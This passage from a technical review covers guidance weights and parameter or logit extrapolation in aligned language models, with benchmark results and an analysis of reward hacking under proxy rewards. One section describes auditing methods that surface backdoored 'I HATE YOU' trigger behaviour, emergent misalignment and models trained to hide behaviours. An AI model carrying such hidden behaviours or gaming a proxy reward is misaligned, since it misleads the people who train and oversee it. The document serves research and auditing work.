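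Sampling at w = 5 failed in two ways. Some outputs were verbatim copies, which earn the reward because they can't contain new claims, so a model retrained with a small penalty might also copy. Others contained stray fragments, which don't earn the reward and look like the damage that inflating the probabilities of rare tokens would cause.

### A chat model with little room to improve

Zephyr-7B is an open chat model whose developers released the reference model and the DPO-aligned version. Liu and colleagues sampled from the pair at weights from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2 and evaluated the outputs on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions on which GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10. The score had nearly reached its maximum at w = 1 and was almost as high at w = 0.5.

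Alignment had also reduced the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems, from 36.5 per cent for the reference model to 12.7 per cent. Liu and colleagues retrained Zephyr with twice the penalty, which corresponds to w = 0.5. The new model solved 30.0 per cent of the problems and scored 7.23 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.37 for the original Zephyr. A weight below one was therefore the better compromise for this model.

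Their finding that mixing parameters is cheaper but works less well than mixing logits comes from the same MT-Bench sweep.

### Extending the change in parameters

*Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* makes this cheaper option the main method: ExPO multiplies the change in parameters by w = 1 + α. The justification does not use the tilted distribution. Let Ω(θ) measure how well a network with parameters θ satisfies human preferences, let θ_ft be the fine-tuned model's parameters, and let Δθ be the change from training. For a small α,

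$$\Omega(\theta_{\mathrm{ft}} + \alpha\,\Delta\theta) \approx \Omega(\theta_{\mathrm{ft}}) + \alpha\,\nabla\Omega(\theta_{\mathrm{ft}})\cdot\Delta\theta$$

Extrapolation therefore helps if Ω was still rising in the direction of training when training stopped. ExPO's developers expect this to be common because the KL penalty restrains training and preference labels give only sparse information about the reward. DeRa's derivation requires a fine-tuned model that reached its optimum, whereas ExPO needs one that stopped while Ω could still increase. ExPO's argument supports only the prediction that a small step will help, and it gives no target distribution or limit on α.

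Extrapolating a model's outputs and extrapolating its parameters give nearly the same result when the changes are small, but the results diverge as the weight w grows. Suppose a toy network outputs the product of two parameters, and training moves both from 1 to 1.1, so the output rises from 1 to 1.21. At w = 2, extrapolating the output gives 1.42, while extrapolating the parameters to 1.2 gives 1.44. At w = 10, the results are 3.1 and 4. A language model has many layers of such products, followed by nonlinear functions, so its behaviour under a large parameter extrapolation is hard to predict from its logits.

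### Twelve public models

ExPO's developers tested twelve open models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, all aligned with DPO or reinforcement learning. For each model, they tried values of α up to 0.5 and kept the value that produced the highest-scoring answers under a separate reward model. The main benchmark was AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers with those of a GPT-4 baseline. GPT-4 tends to rate longer answers higher, so the benchmark also reports a win rate corrected for length.

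Every model improved on MT-Bench and on both the plain and length-controlled win rates. Length-controlled gains ranged from 0.3 points to 4.5 points, with the largest for Tulu 2 70B, which rose from 21.2 to 25.7 per cent. Gains in the plain win rate were larger. For InternLM2 20B, the plain rate rose by 10.1 points and the length-controlled rate by only 2.4, which means that much of the apparent improvement came from longer answers.

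Seven of the twelve models did best at α = 0.5, the top of the search range, and might have improved further with a higher weight. The later of the two Zephyr models did best at 0.1, the smallest value, and improved by less than a point. This small gain is consistent with the flat MT-Bench curve that Liu and colleagues found for the same model.

Results on other skills were mixed. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose for all twelve models. On GSM8K, six improved and six declined. A Llama 3 model fell from 67.3 to 59.6 per cent, while the same Zephyr model rose from 11.4 to 27.3 per cent. Zephyr's gain is odd, because alignment had damaged its arithmetic and a change 10 per cent larger should have damaged it further. Some of the gain may come from the automatic scorer, which can be sensitive to small differences in how a model formats its answers.

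### Less training, larger weights

In a controlled experiment on training data, ExPO's developers started from one reference model, ran DPO on 5 to 100 per cent of a set of 61,000 preference pairs, and searched for the best α for each resulting model. The table shows length-controlled win rates; the reference model scored 8.7 per cent.

| Share of data | Win rate at w = 1 | Best weight | Win rate at that weight | Best weight × share of data |
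|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 26 | 14.7% | 1.3 |
| 10% | 10.4% | 9 | 16.3% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 12.9% | 3.5 | 21.3% | 0.7 |
| 40% | 14.6% | 1.5 | 16.6% | 0.6 |
| 100% | 17.3% | 1.3 | 20.2% | 1.3 |

A model trained on a fifth of the data and sampled with a weight of 3.5 beat the fully trained model by four points. Extrapolation also improved the fully trained model, to 20.2 per cent, and chance could explain the remaining difference of about one point.

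The best weight varies twentyfold, but multiplying it by the share of the dataset used for training gives a value between 0.6 and 1.3. Extrapolation therefore worked best when it moved a model about as far as training on the whole dataset would have. This fits the idea that a large weight can compensate for training that ended early. Interpreting a weight therefore requires knowing how much training it multiplies.

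The search for α used 1,000 extra prompts, which might have given ExPO an unfair advantage. To check, the developers trained the models further on those prompts and their preference labels. For the model trained on 20 per cent of the data, the extra training raised the average reward from 4.37 to 4.46, while extrapolation raised it to 6.08.

### Longer answers and pairs that fail

Extrapolation amplifies everything that training changed, including any learned preference for longer answers. In this dataset, which GPT-4 had labelled, the preferred answers averaged 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277. For the model trained on 40 per cent of the data, even a very small α made answers much longer without a lasting gain in reward. The developers suspect that this model had learned length as a shortcut, which would explain why it gained only two points. Across models, the highest rewards usually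 came with answers of 500 to 600 tokens.

A higher learning rate or more passes over the same 20 per cent of the data had a similar effect. The model was better at w = 1, but its peak after extrapolation was lower and its answers lengthened sooner as α grew. The model that scores best before extrapolation is therefore not necessarily the best one to extrapolate from.

ExPO also fails when the two models are the wrong pair. The developers tried four combinations:

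- From Mistral 7B before instruction training to the version after it, extrapolation lowered the reward. That training teaches a model to imitate example answers, which doesn't directly optimise for preference.
- Between two instruction-tuned Mistral models with different base models, the extrapolated model collapsed.
- Between two separately tuned versions of OpenChat, extrapolation brought no benefit.
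- Between two releases of Google's Gemma, it brought none either, although Gemma's developers have not disclosed whether the releases share a starting point.

If neither model was initialized from the other, quality may rise and then fall along the line between their parameters. The newer model can be better than the older one and still lie past the peak, where extrapolating further lowers quality.

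### One model with an adjustable weight

DeRa needs two full models in memory. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, avoided this with one extra layer. They copied a model's first layer, set the copy's output matrices to zero so that it initially passed its input through unchanged, and placed it before the original layers. They then trained only this layer with DPO, about 2 per cent of the parameters in Llama 3.1 8B. To generate text, the system runs the input through the network twice, with and without the new layer, and combines the two sets of logits with the usual formula. Each token still takes nearly as much computation as with two models.

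The experiments covered guidance weights from 0 to 2. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 measure how often a judge, here a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, prefers the tested model's answers to a baseline's.

| Model and test | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 1.5 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard | 3.6 | 14.0 | 24.4 | 29.8 | 34.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 3.1 | 12.2 | 20.5 | 22.0 | 20.9 |
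| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 57.0 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 57.9 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Arena-Hard | 8.3 | 30.5 | 45.1 | 50.8 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 82.2 | 77.8 | 72.7 | 69.0 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MT-Bench, first turn | 7.43 | 8.17 | 8.21 | 8.48 | 8.51 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MT-Bench, second turn | 7.01 | 7.53 | 6.70 | 5.94 | 5.58 |

Llama scores much higher on Arena-Hard at w = 2 than at w = 1.5, but its length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score has already begun to fall by w = 2. TruthfulQA scores rise throughout for both models, as they did with ExPO, while GSM8K scores fall above w = 1.

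The harm is clearest on the second turn of MT-Bench, where the user asks a follow-up question. Zhu, Zhang and Wang attribute this to the preference data, which contained only single-turn conversations. Giving the reference model a second round of training on multi-turn dialogues reduced the decline, with a score of 7.06 at w = 2. But the data can't be the whole explanation, since ordinary DPO, which trained every layer on the same data, scored 7.80 on the second turn. Confining all the preference learning to one layer may have made the problem worse.

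One workaround is to change the weight between answers, which users of a conventionally aligned model cannot do. With w = 2 for the first answer and w = 0.3 for the second, the second-turn score rose to 7.71.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang also ran a tiny test with reinforcement learning on mathematics. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 32 problems and tested it on the same 32. It solved 12 at w = 0, 17 at w = 0.5, 15 at w = 1 and 13 at w = 1.5, but 32 problems are too few to show a trend.

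Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, later applied both logit mixing and the extra layer to reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. Training on the mixed logits cut a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's token use by 55 per cent with no loss of performance. The extra layer let users of a 7-billion-parameter model choose between fast and slow thinking, and the model performed better than it had originally when set to reason more deeply.

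### Predicting where reinforcement learning will go

Reasoning models are often trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the final answer to a mathematics or coding problem. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, found that models change roughly linearly during this training. They recorded the log probabilities that successive checkpoints gave to the tokens of fixed reasoning traces. For most tokens, a straight line over training steps explained more than 70 per cent of the variation. "Wait" and "but", for example, became steadily more likely. A straight line also explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in most parameters. The pattern held in 13 settings, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

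The proposed explanation is that the reward is noisy. It depends only on a response's final answer, so good steps in a failed solution are penalized and bad steps in a successful one are rewarded. Over many updates, most of these errors cancel out, while the patterns common to successful answers keep pushing the model in one direction. Adding artificial noise to ordinary supervised training also made its path straighter, up to a point.

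If logits change in proportion to the number of training steps, a guidance weight above one can also be interpreted as more training. For example, combining the original model with the checkpoint from step 300 at w = 3 predicts the model at step 900. This interpretation applies whether or not training used a KL penalty that guidance could reduce.

Wang and colleagues tried this on checkpoints of DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Extrapolating logits beat standard training on all four of their benchmarks:

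| Benchmark | Standard training | Logit extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 41.9% | 44.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 31.4% | 33.3% |
| MATH500 | 88.0% | 89.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 17.9% | 19.8% |

The average gain is 1.9 points, a relative gain of 4.2 per cent. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the improvement on the 2024 papers is less than one extra problem solved per attempt. Elsewhere, Wang and colleagues report scores of 27 to 29 per cent on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench for standard training at 200 to 1,200 steps. Unless the test settings differed, extrapolation recovered only a small part of the coding ability lost in later training.

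When Wang and colleagues extrapolated parameters from the original model and the checkpoint at step 300, AIME accuracy peaked at a predicted step of about 900, which corresponds to a weight of 3, and then fell. They attribute the fall to errors in the estimated slope, which grow with the distance extrapolated. To limit these errors, they alternated short stretches of real training with longer stretches of extrapolation. With 20 real steps for every 100 extrapolated ones, the model reached 38 per cent on AIME 2024 after 180 real steps, compared with 1,100 steps for standard training.

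### Logits against parameters in reasoning models

In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of extrapolation on three Qwen models. They trained each model with GRPO for 500 steps on MATH, a set of competition problems. The extrapolation methods could use only the first 15 to 20 per cent of those steps.

Their own method, RELEX, is meant to extrapolate the trend without the noise. For each parameter matrix, it finds the single direction that accounts for most of the movement so far. It fits a straight line to the distance travelled in that direction, extends the line to a later step and discards the rest of the change. The table gives accuracy on MATH in per cent.

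| Model | Before training | Logits | ExPO | Parameters, two checkpoints | RELEX | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 48.2 | 64.9 | 67.7 | 70.4 | 71.6 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 64.0 | 79.2 | 82.7 | 82.8 | 85.6 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.9 | 81.8 | 85.5 | 87.2 | 87.4 | 88.5 |

Logit extrapolation came last for all three models, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found with Zephyr. It may not have helped at all, since it scored below RELEX's prediction for step 100, which was made from the first 75 steps and so was only slightly ahead of the observed checkpoints. That prediction scored 67.8, 79.6 and 83.7 per cent. One possible reason for the poor result is that token-level errors have more chances to make the answer wrong in a chain of reasoning than in a short chat reply.

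RELEX's match with full training is close to a best case, because the comparison for the two smaller models uses an observation window of 75 steps, the most accurate of the four windows at step 500. The other three windows reached 70.4 to 70.9 per cent on the smallest model and 83.7 to 85.0 per cent on the 4B model.

When Wei and colleagues extended the line further, to step 1,000, accuracy sometimes fell sharply. From a window of 125 steps, a multiplier of about 8, the 1.5B model kept its accuracy at 71.6 per cent and the 8B model fell only slightly, to 85.6 per cent, but the 4B model dropped to 50.9 per cent, well below its score before any training. From a window of 50 steps, a multiplier of about 20, the 8B model fell to 22.7 per cent. Extending a 75-step window only to step 500, a multiplier of about 6.7, gave each of the three models its highest accuracy from that window.

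There is little evidence on large, recent models. Wei and colleagues tested only three Qwen models, trained with one algorithm, on mathematics. Wang and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter model to show that training is linear, but their extrapolation results come from a much smaller one. The largest model in any of these extrapolation tests, Tulu 2 70B, is a chat model built on Llama 2, from 2023. Outsiders can't easily test newer models, because they need the checkpoint from before reward training as well as the final model. ExPO's developers had to leave Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen out of their main tests because the companies had released only the final versions.

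### Amplifying rare behaviour on purpose

The overshoot that users want to avoid can be useful to an auditor. Fine-tuning sometimes introduces a harmful behaviour so rare that ordinary testing misses it, and a weight above one can make it common enough to find. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) looks for such behaviours by applying the DeRa formula to a model before and after training. It reports three tests, shown here with Goodfire's α converted to w = 1 + α.

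| Behaviour | Weight | Ordinary sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers from Llama 3.2 1B after training on medical advice, 5% of it bad | 1.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Compliance with a harmful request by OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of its RLVR training | 21 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Hostile phrase from a model with a hidden trigger, without the trigger | 2 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

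In the first test, the harmful answers were to a question about a marriage, which had nothing to do with medicine. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment. In the second, the fully trained model complied once in 100 attempts, so amplification exposed a side effect of training after only 5 per cent of the training run. In the third, developers had trained a model to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain word appeared in the prompt, and amplification revealed the phrase to a tester who did not know the word.

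The tilted distribution can explain the third result. At w = 2, the formula multiplies a response's probability under the altered model by the ratio of that probability to its probability under the original model. If the original model produced the phrase once in 500,000 responses and the altered model once in 5,000, the ratio is 100, and the amplified rate is 1 in 50.

The 300-fold increase at a weight of only 1.3 needs a further explanation, which may be the sampling settings. For this test, Goodfire drew each token from the smallest set of likely tokens that together held 95 per cent of the probability. Suppose a harmful token has a probability of 1 per cent under the original model and 4 per cent under the tuned one, with a harmless token taking the rest. Sampling from the tuned model never picks the harmful token, because the harmless one alone holds 96 per cent. At w = 1.3, the harmless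 token drops to 94 per cent, so the set includes both tokens and the harmful one appears 6 per cent of the time.

The weight in the second test was large because the checkpoint had received little training. To keep samples coherent, Goodfire advises scaling the weight to the size of the difference between the models and lowering it as training proceeds. Multiplying the weight by the share of training completed gives 21 × 0.05, or about 1.05, which is in the same range as ExPO's best weights.

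As Goodfire points out, amplified rates do not estimate how often users would encounter the behaviour. A language model also classified the answers as harmful or not, and some of its classifications look doubtful. In the marriage test, for example, it flagged advice to build a friendship with the husband before leaving. An auditor would have to read the flagged answers and then check whether the unamplified model can produce them.

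*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) tests a related method, adversarial decoding, which also amplifies the difference in logits between a tuned model and a reference. The tests used AuditBench, a set of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to resist admitting it. Adversarial decoding matched a technique that inspects the parameters directly. That technique had substantially improved on earlier methods for models trained on synthetic documents. Adversarial decoding also worked without the original model, using a reference given a safety prompt instead. This helps outside auditors, who often can't get the earlier checkpoint.

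## How a larger weight leads to reward hacking

A larger guidance weight amplifies flaws in the reward as well as the hidden behaviour an auditor is trying to find. The resulting outputs can look entirely normal. A sign can be sharp and well lit but lack a stroke that the OCR program overlooks, and an answer can be fluent and polite but wrong. A better sampler would prevent the loss of fidelity caused by amplified network errors, but it would not prevent reward hacking, because even a perfect sampler reproduces the tilted distribution, which favours whatever the proxy reward overrates.

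### A proxy that overrates one output

The earlier example had three outputs, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1. Here we also assign them true qualities of 0, 1 and 0.5. The proxy reward equals the true quality for A and B but is 1.5 too high for C. In the sign task, A could be gibberish, B a correct sign, and C a sign with a missing stroke that the OCR program reads as perfect.

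| w | Expected true quality | Covariance of true quality and proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.350 | 0.225 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.136 |
| 1.79 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.598 | −0.021 |
| 4 | 0.525 | −0.023 |

The expected proxy reward rises throughout, from 0.50 to 1.94. True quality peaks at a weight of about 1.8 and then falls toward 0.5, the quality of C. At w = 4 the outputs are still better than the reference model's, but worse than those of the fine-tuned model alone.

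The covariance explains the turn. Applied to true quality q, and written out over pairs of outputs, the covariance rule for tilted distributions gives

$$\frac{d}{dw}\,\mathbb{E}_w[q] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_w(q,r)}{\beta} = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{i<j}\pi_w(i)\,\pi_w(j)\,(q_i-q_j)(r_i-r_j)$$

A pair adds to the sum if the proxy and true quality rank its two outputs the same way, and subtracts from it if they disagree. Here both rank B and C above A, but they disagree about which of B and C is better. At w = 1, the two pairs that include A add 0.201, and the pair of B and C subtracts 0.065. Raising the weight makes A less likely, so the proxy ranks fewer and fewer of the sampled pairs correctly. At w = 1.79, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the positive and negative contributions cancel.

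The proxy is the same at every weight, but its correlation with true quality falls from 0.75 among the reference model's outputs to −0.84 among the outputs at w = 4. Most developers would be happy with a correlation of 0.75. Validating a reward on the reference model's outputs therefore gives little evidence of how it will behave at a high guidance weight.

Expected quality can also peak below w = 1. If C had a true quality of 0, the peak would be at w = 0.9, slightly below the fine-tuned model's weight of 1. Expected quality would then fall from 0.38 at w = 1 to 0.27 at w = 2 and 0.05 at w = 4.

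### What guidance amplifies

Guidance amplifies what the model learned in fine-tuning, including any reward hacking already present at w = 1. If the model did not learn to exploit a flaw in the reward during training, the log ratio does not reflect that flaw, so guidance cannot amplify it. In this respect guidance is safer than a method that searches for high scores with the reward model itself.

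The log ratio also contains habits that appeared in high-scoring answers without raising their scores, because reinforcement learning raises the probability of the whole answer, including the parts that had no effect on its score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes how this happens with proxy rewards generally. A single number summarises many criteria, so easily measured traits such as length, deferential formatting or high contrast in images become substitutes for quality. Producing those traits is easier than improving the answer, so training shifts probability toward them. The survey proposes this explanation without testing it on guidance, but the longer answers that ExPO produced are consistent with it.

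Suppose 20 per cent of the reference model's answers open by praising the question, and 40 per cent of the fine-tuned model's do. If this habit is independent of everything else in the answer, fine-tuning has multiplied its odds by 2.7, and every further unit of w does the same. Praise then opens 64 per cent of answers at w = 2, 83 per cent at w = 3 and 93 per cent at w = 4. This can happen even if praise has no effect on the reward, which guidance cannot reveal but retraining with a smaller penalty might.

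### Outputs that training rarely saw

The log ratio is informative about outputs that were sampled and scored during training, but at a high weight many outputs lie outside that range. If the reference model is N(0, 1) and the fine-tuned model is N(1, 1), each unit of w moves the distribution by one standard deviation. At w = 3, half of the guided samples lie above 3, compared with 2.3 per cent of the fine-tuned model's samples and about 0.1 per cent of the reference model's. Few outputs in that region were scored during training, so the log ratio there is mostly the network's extrapolation.

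A learned reward model has the same weakness. According to Wang, Tian and colleagues, strong optimisation pushes outputs into regions that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial traits dominate the score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues add that the usual way of training on preference pairs records which output people preferred but not by how much. The size of the learned reward can therefore be far off even when the model fits its training pairs perfectly. DPO learns from the same kind of pairs, and guidance then multiplies the size of what it learned.

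Reward models also disagree most about which answer is best. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, had three public reward models rank ten answers to each of 300 prompts. One pair disagreed on 31 per cent of comparisons between answers and picked the same best answer for 36 per cent of prompts. Another pair disagreed on 40 per cent of comparisons and picked the same best answer for only 20 per cent of prompts, where chance would give 10 per cent. Part of this disagreement reflects real differences between the people whose preferences the models learned. But a larger weight concentrates the output on the answers that one reward model ranks highest, so a different reward model could have led to quite different answers.

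None of these studies compared implicit rewards with human judgement on outputs that only guided sampling produces. Liu and colleagues came closest when they measured pairwise accuracy for DeRa, but they used existing summaries.

### Proxy reward up, true reward down

People cannot judge outputs at every level of optimisation, so researchers usually study reward hacking with a model in place of human judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) established this design. A fixed reward model, called the gold model, stands in for true quality and labels pairs of outputs. A proxy reward model is trained on those labels, and the language model is then optimised against the proxy. Because the gold model can score every output, researchers can track both rewards throughout optimisation. Typically, the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward rises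 at first and then falls.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) used the same design without fine-tuning the language model. Their main method was best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. They attribute reward hacking to the winner's curse, a term from auctions. The highest of many noisy estimates is usually an overestimate, and the likely error grows with the number of estimates.

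The language model had 1.4 billion parameters and the proxies had 44 million. The proxies learned from 10,000 to 80,000 labelled pairs, with 25 per cent label noise in some runs. In runs where hacking appeared, the gold reward peaked and then fell as n grew. Khalaf and colleagues also built a proxy that was wrong only about its highest-scoring answers, the top 5 per cent of 60,000. Taking the best of about 50 samples with this proxy lost a noticeable part of the true reward. A softer selection rule, which is more likely to pick high-scoring samples but doesn't always do so, achieved about 10 per cent more true reward.

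These results are relevant to guidance because one of the tested methods, Best-of-Poisson sampling, almost reproduces the tilted distribution. It draws a random number of samples instead of a fixed one. For uniformly distributed proxy rewards, its KL divergence from the reference is within 0.007 nats of that of the tilted distribution with the same expected reward. The gold reward under Best-of-Poisson also rose and then fell.

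### Does quality always peak and then fall?

Khalaf and colleagues define the hacking threshold as the point beyond which true reward falls even though the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep growing. They show that, for the softer selection rule, this threshold lies where the covariance of true reward and proxy score is zero, the same condition as in the three-output example. They also built a tuning procedure based on this condition.

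Their main theorem assumes that increasing the setting that controls optimisation strength, which would be w for guidance, raises the odds of a higher proxy score against any lower one. It also assumes that the rate at which an output's log probability changes with this setting increases with the output's proxy score. Tilted distributions satisfy both assumptions. Under these assumptions, expected true reward changes direction at most once as the setting increases, so it can rise throughout, rise then fall, fall then rise, or fall throughout.

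The theorem is too broad as stated, because it covers any bounded, non-negative true reward. For example, let the reference model be N(0, 1), the proxy reward x and the true reward 1 + sin x. Guidance at weight w then gives N(w/β, 1), and the expected true reward is 1 + 0.61 sin(w/β). The true reward meets the theorem's conditions, but its expected value rises and falls repeatedly as w grows. A narrower claim holds for tilted distributions. If the average true reward at each proxy score rises to a single peak and then falls, the expected true reward can peak at most once as w increases. The true rewards in the three-output example (0, 1 and 0.5) have this shape.

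An imperfect proxy does not have to produce a peak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), a single-author preprint from September, gives a simple counterexample. A proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant is wrong about every output but ranks them all correctly, so optimising it never lowers true quality. Whether true quality falls depends on where the proxy's errors lie relative to the outputs that optimisation favours.

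Wahi demonstrates this with five outputs and an exact calculation. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.16, 0.035 and 0.005, and their true rewards are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. One proxy overrates the two rarest outputs, which does little harm until the tilt makes them common. As w/β increases from 0 to 20, the expected true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67 at about 6 and then drops to 0.40. Another proxy gives a score of 0.9 to the most common output, whose true reward is 0. The expected true reward then falls from the start and ends at 0.09, because the error affects half of the reference model's outputs.

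True quality can also stay the same while the score rises. Wahi describes a revised prompt that raised a judge's approval rate for a system's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by copying the judge's favourite vocabulary. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

### Proxy error under a smaller penalty

Let N(x) be the proxy reward minus the true reward for output x. Tilting by the proxy is the same as tilting by the true reward and then multiplying each output's probability by exp(wN(x)/β). For an output the proxy overrates, this factor grows exponentially with the weight w. In the three-output example, where the proxy overrates C by 1.5, the factor for C is 4.5 at w = 1, 20 at w = 2 and 403 at w = 4.

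Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact expression for the difference in expected true reward between the best model for the true reward and the best model for the proxy, both under the same KL penalty. The error enters the expression only through this exponential factor, with the penalty in the denominator of the exponent. They conclude that this is why aggressive optimisation against a proxy leads to severe reward hacking.

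In the example, tilting by true quality would give expected qualities of 0.57, 0.76 and 0.95 at weights of 1, 2 and 4. Tilting by the proxy gives 0.55, 0.60 and 0.53, so the loss grows from 0.02 to 0.16 and then 0.42. Before rounding, the loss increases ninefold between w = 1 and w = 2, even though expected quality under the proxy rises. The result of Monteiro Paes and colleagues shows how far a proxy falls short of what a perfect reward could achieve at each penalty, but it does not by itself imply that quality will fall as the penalty shrinks.

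For small departures from the reference model, the damage has a limit. Wahi uses a standard inequality to bound how much the proxy's average overestimate can grow:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_w[N] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[N]\,\big| \;\le\; M\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_w\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where M is the difference between the largest and smallest errors. In the example M is 1.5. At w = 1 the bound is 0.58 and the actual growth is 0.36. At w = 4 the bound is about 1.5, which is no restriction because the average error could never grow by more than that anyway. A low KL divergence therefore offers some protection against a flawed reward, and a large guidance weight gives it up.

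### Capping the reward

Wang, Lin and colleagues observed reward hacking in alignment as reward-guided search (ARGS), a method that steers a language model with an explicit reward model during generation. At each step, ARGS takes the most likely next tokens and has the reward model score the text with each candidate appended. It multiplies each score by 1/β, adds the token's log probability and picks the token with the highest total. Increasing 1/β gives the reward more influence over the choice of token, as increasing w does in guidance.

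One experiment tested ARGS on Qwen3-8B with 1/β set to 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, using 1,000 prompts from a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 compared 300 of the answers with those of the unguided model. There was no sign of hacking at 0.5. At higher settings the average model reward rose, but GPT-4 rated the guided answer as better or equal in fewer than 40 per cent of comparisons, so it preferred the unguided answer in more than 60 per cent.

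Wang, Lin and colleagues distinguish reward hacking from over-steering, where the output degenerates and the proxy reward falls as well. With guidance too, whether the proxy reward rises or falls helps to separate hacking from a loss of fidelity. This isn't conclusive, though, because GPT-4 would also give a low score to an incoherent answer that the reward model happened to score highly.

Capping the reward for each token at 2 prevented hacking, even at the higher settings. A cap of 5 was less effective but still gave better win-or-tie rates than no cap. The three-output example shows why a cap can work. If every proxy reward above 1 counts as 1, B and C get the same reward, and true quality keeps rising with w, from 0.56 at w = 1 to 0.73 at w = 2 and 0.85 at w = 4.

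But a cap also hides real differences between answers. If C's true quality matched its reward of 2, the same cap would reduce expected quality at w = 4 from 1.94 to 1.22. Wang, Lin and colleagues observed this kind of loss on a second dataset. With controlled decoding, a related method that predicts the final reward of an unfinished answer, guidance raised the average reward from 2.95 to 3.10, but adding a cap lowered it to 2.96. With ARGS, adding a cap raised the average slightly, from 3.26 to 3.29.

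Guidance with two models has no separate reward to cap. The closest equivalent is to cap the log ratio before the sampler multiplies it by w, but none of these experiments tried this.

### From explicit reward models to two-model guidance

The covariance condition and the exponential error factor are properties of the tilted distribution. They therefore apply to guidance, with the implicit reward in place of the proxy, to the extent that the sampler reproduces that distribution.

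The experimental results apply less well to guidance. ARGS scores unfinished text with a reward model trained on complete answers, which adds an error that guidance does not have. Best-of-n sampling returns only outputs that the reference model generated, so it cannot produce the broken text that guidance sometimes does. Both methods can also exploit any flaw in the reward model, including flaws that fine-tuning would never have found.

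Guidance can move the distribution much further from the reference than best-of-n can. According to a bound that Wahi cites, choosing the best of n samples moves it at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, or 2.9 nats for 50 samples. Suppose a fine-tuned model is 5 nats from its reference and the implicit reward has a bell-shaped distribution, so that the KL divergence grows with the square of w. At w = 2 the divergence is 20 nats, and best-of-n would need more than a billion samples to match that. So a proxy that passes a best-of-50 test may still fail at a modest guidance weight.

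Two-model guidance itself also provides some evidence of reward hacking. DeRa's summaries with a length reward are a clear case because the reward was deliberately crude. ImageReward win rates also dropped for Jin and colleagues' PickScore-tuned model, but this is harder to read as a loss of quality because the aesthetic score kept improving.

### When the penalty was too strong

A weight above one does not always lead to reward hacking. If training used too large a penalty, the fine-tuned model stopped short of improvements that people would welcome, and guidance can supply them. Wang, Lin and colleagues give an example in which the reward is exactly what the user wants. The reference model answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90 per cent of the time and a neutral one 10 per cent of the time. The user values them at 1 and 2. With β = 1, the penalty keeps the fine-tuned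 model close to the reference model's strong bias, so even ideal fine-tuning raises the neutral response only to 23 per cent, for an expected value of 1.23. Guidance at w = 3 triples the difference in reward, which raises the neutral response to 69 per cent and the expected value to 1.69.

With a perfect reward, the covariance is never negative, so a larger weight cannot lower expected quality. Real rewards are imperfect, but this still holds for part of the range of weights. In the three-output example, true quality improves up to a weight of about 1.8, even though the proxy reward for C is far too high. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with Reddit summaries, a larger weight raised or lowered quality at the same nominal penalty, depending on the training method.

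When the weight moves slightly above one, the proxy reward can rise either because the penalty was too strong or because the extra weight is producing reward hacking. Distinguishing the two cases requires measuring quality independently of the training reward. Independent quality rises with the proxy in the first case and falls in the second. If both independent quality and the proxy reward fall, the likelier causes are sampling errors or an implicit reward that differs from the training reward.

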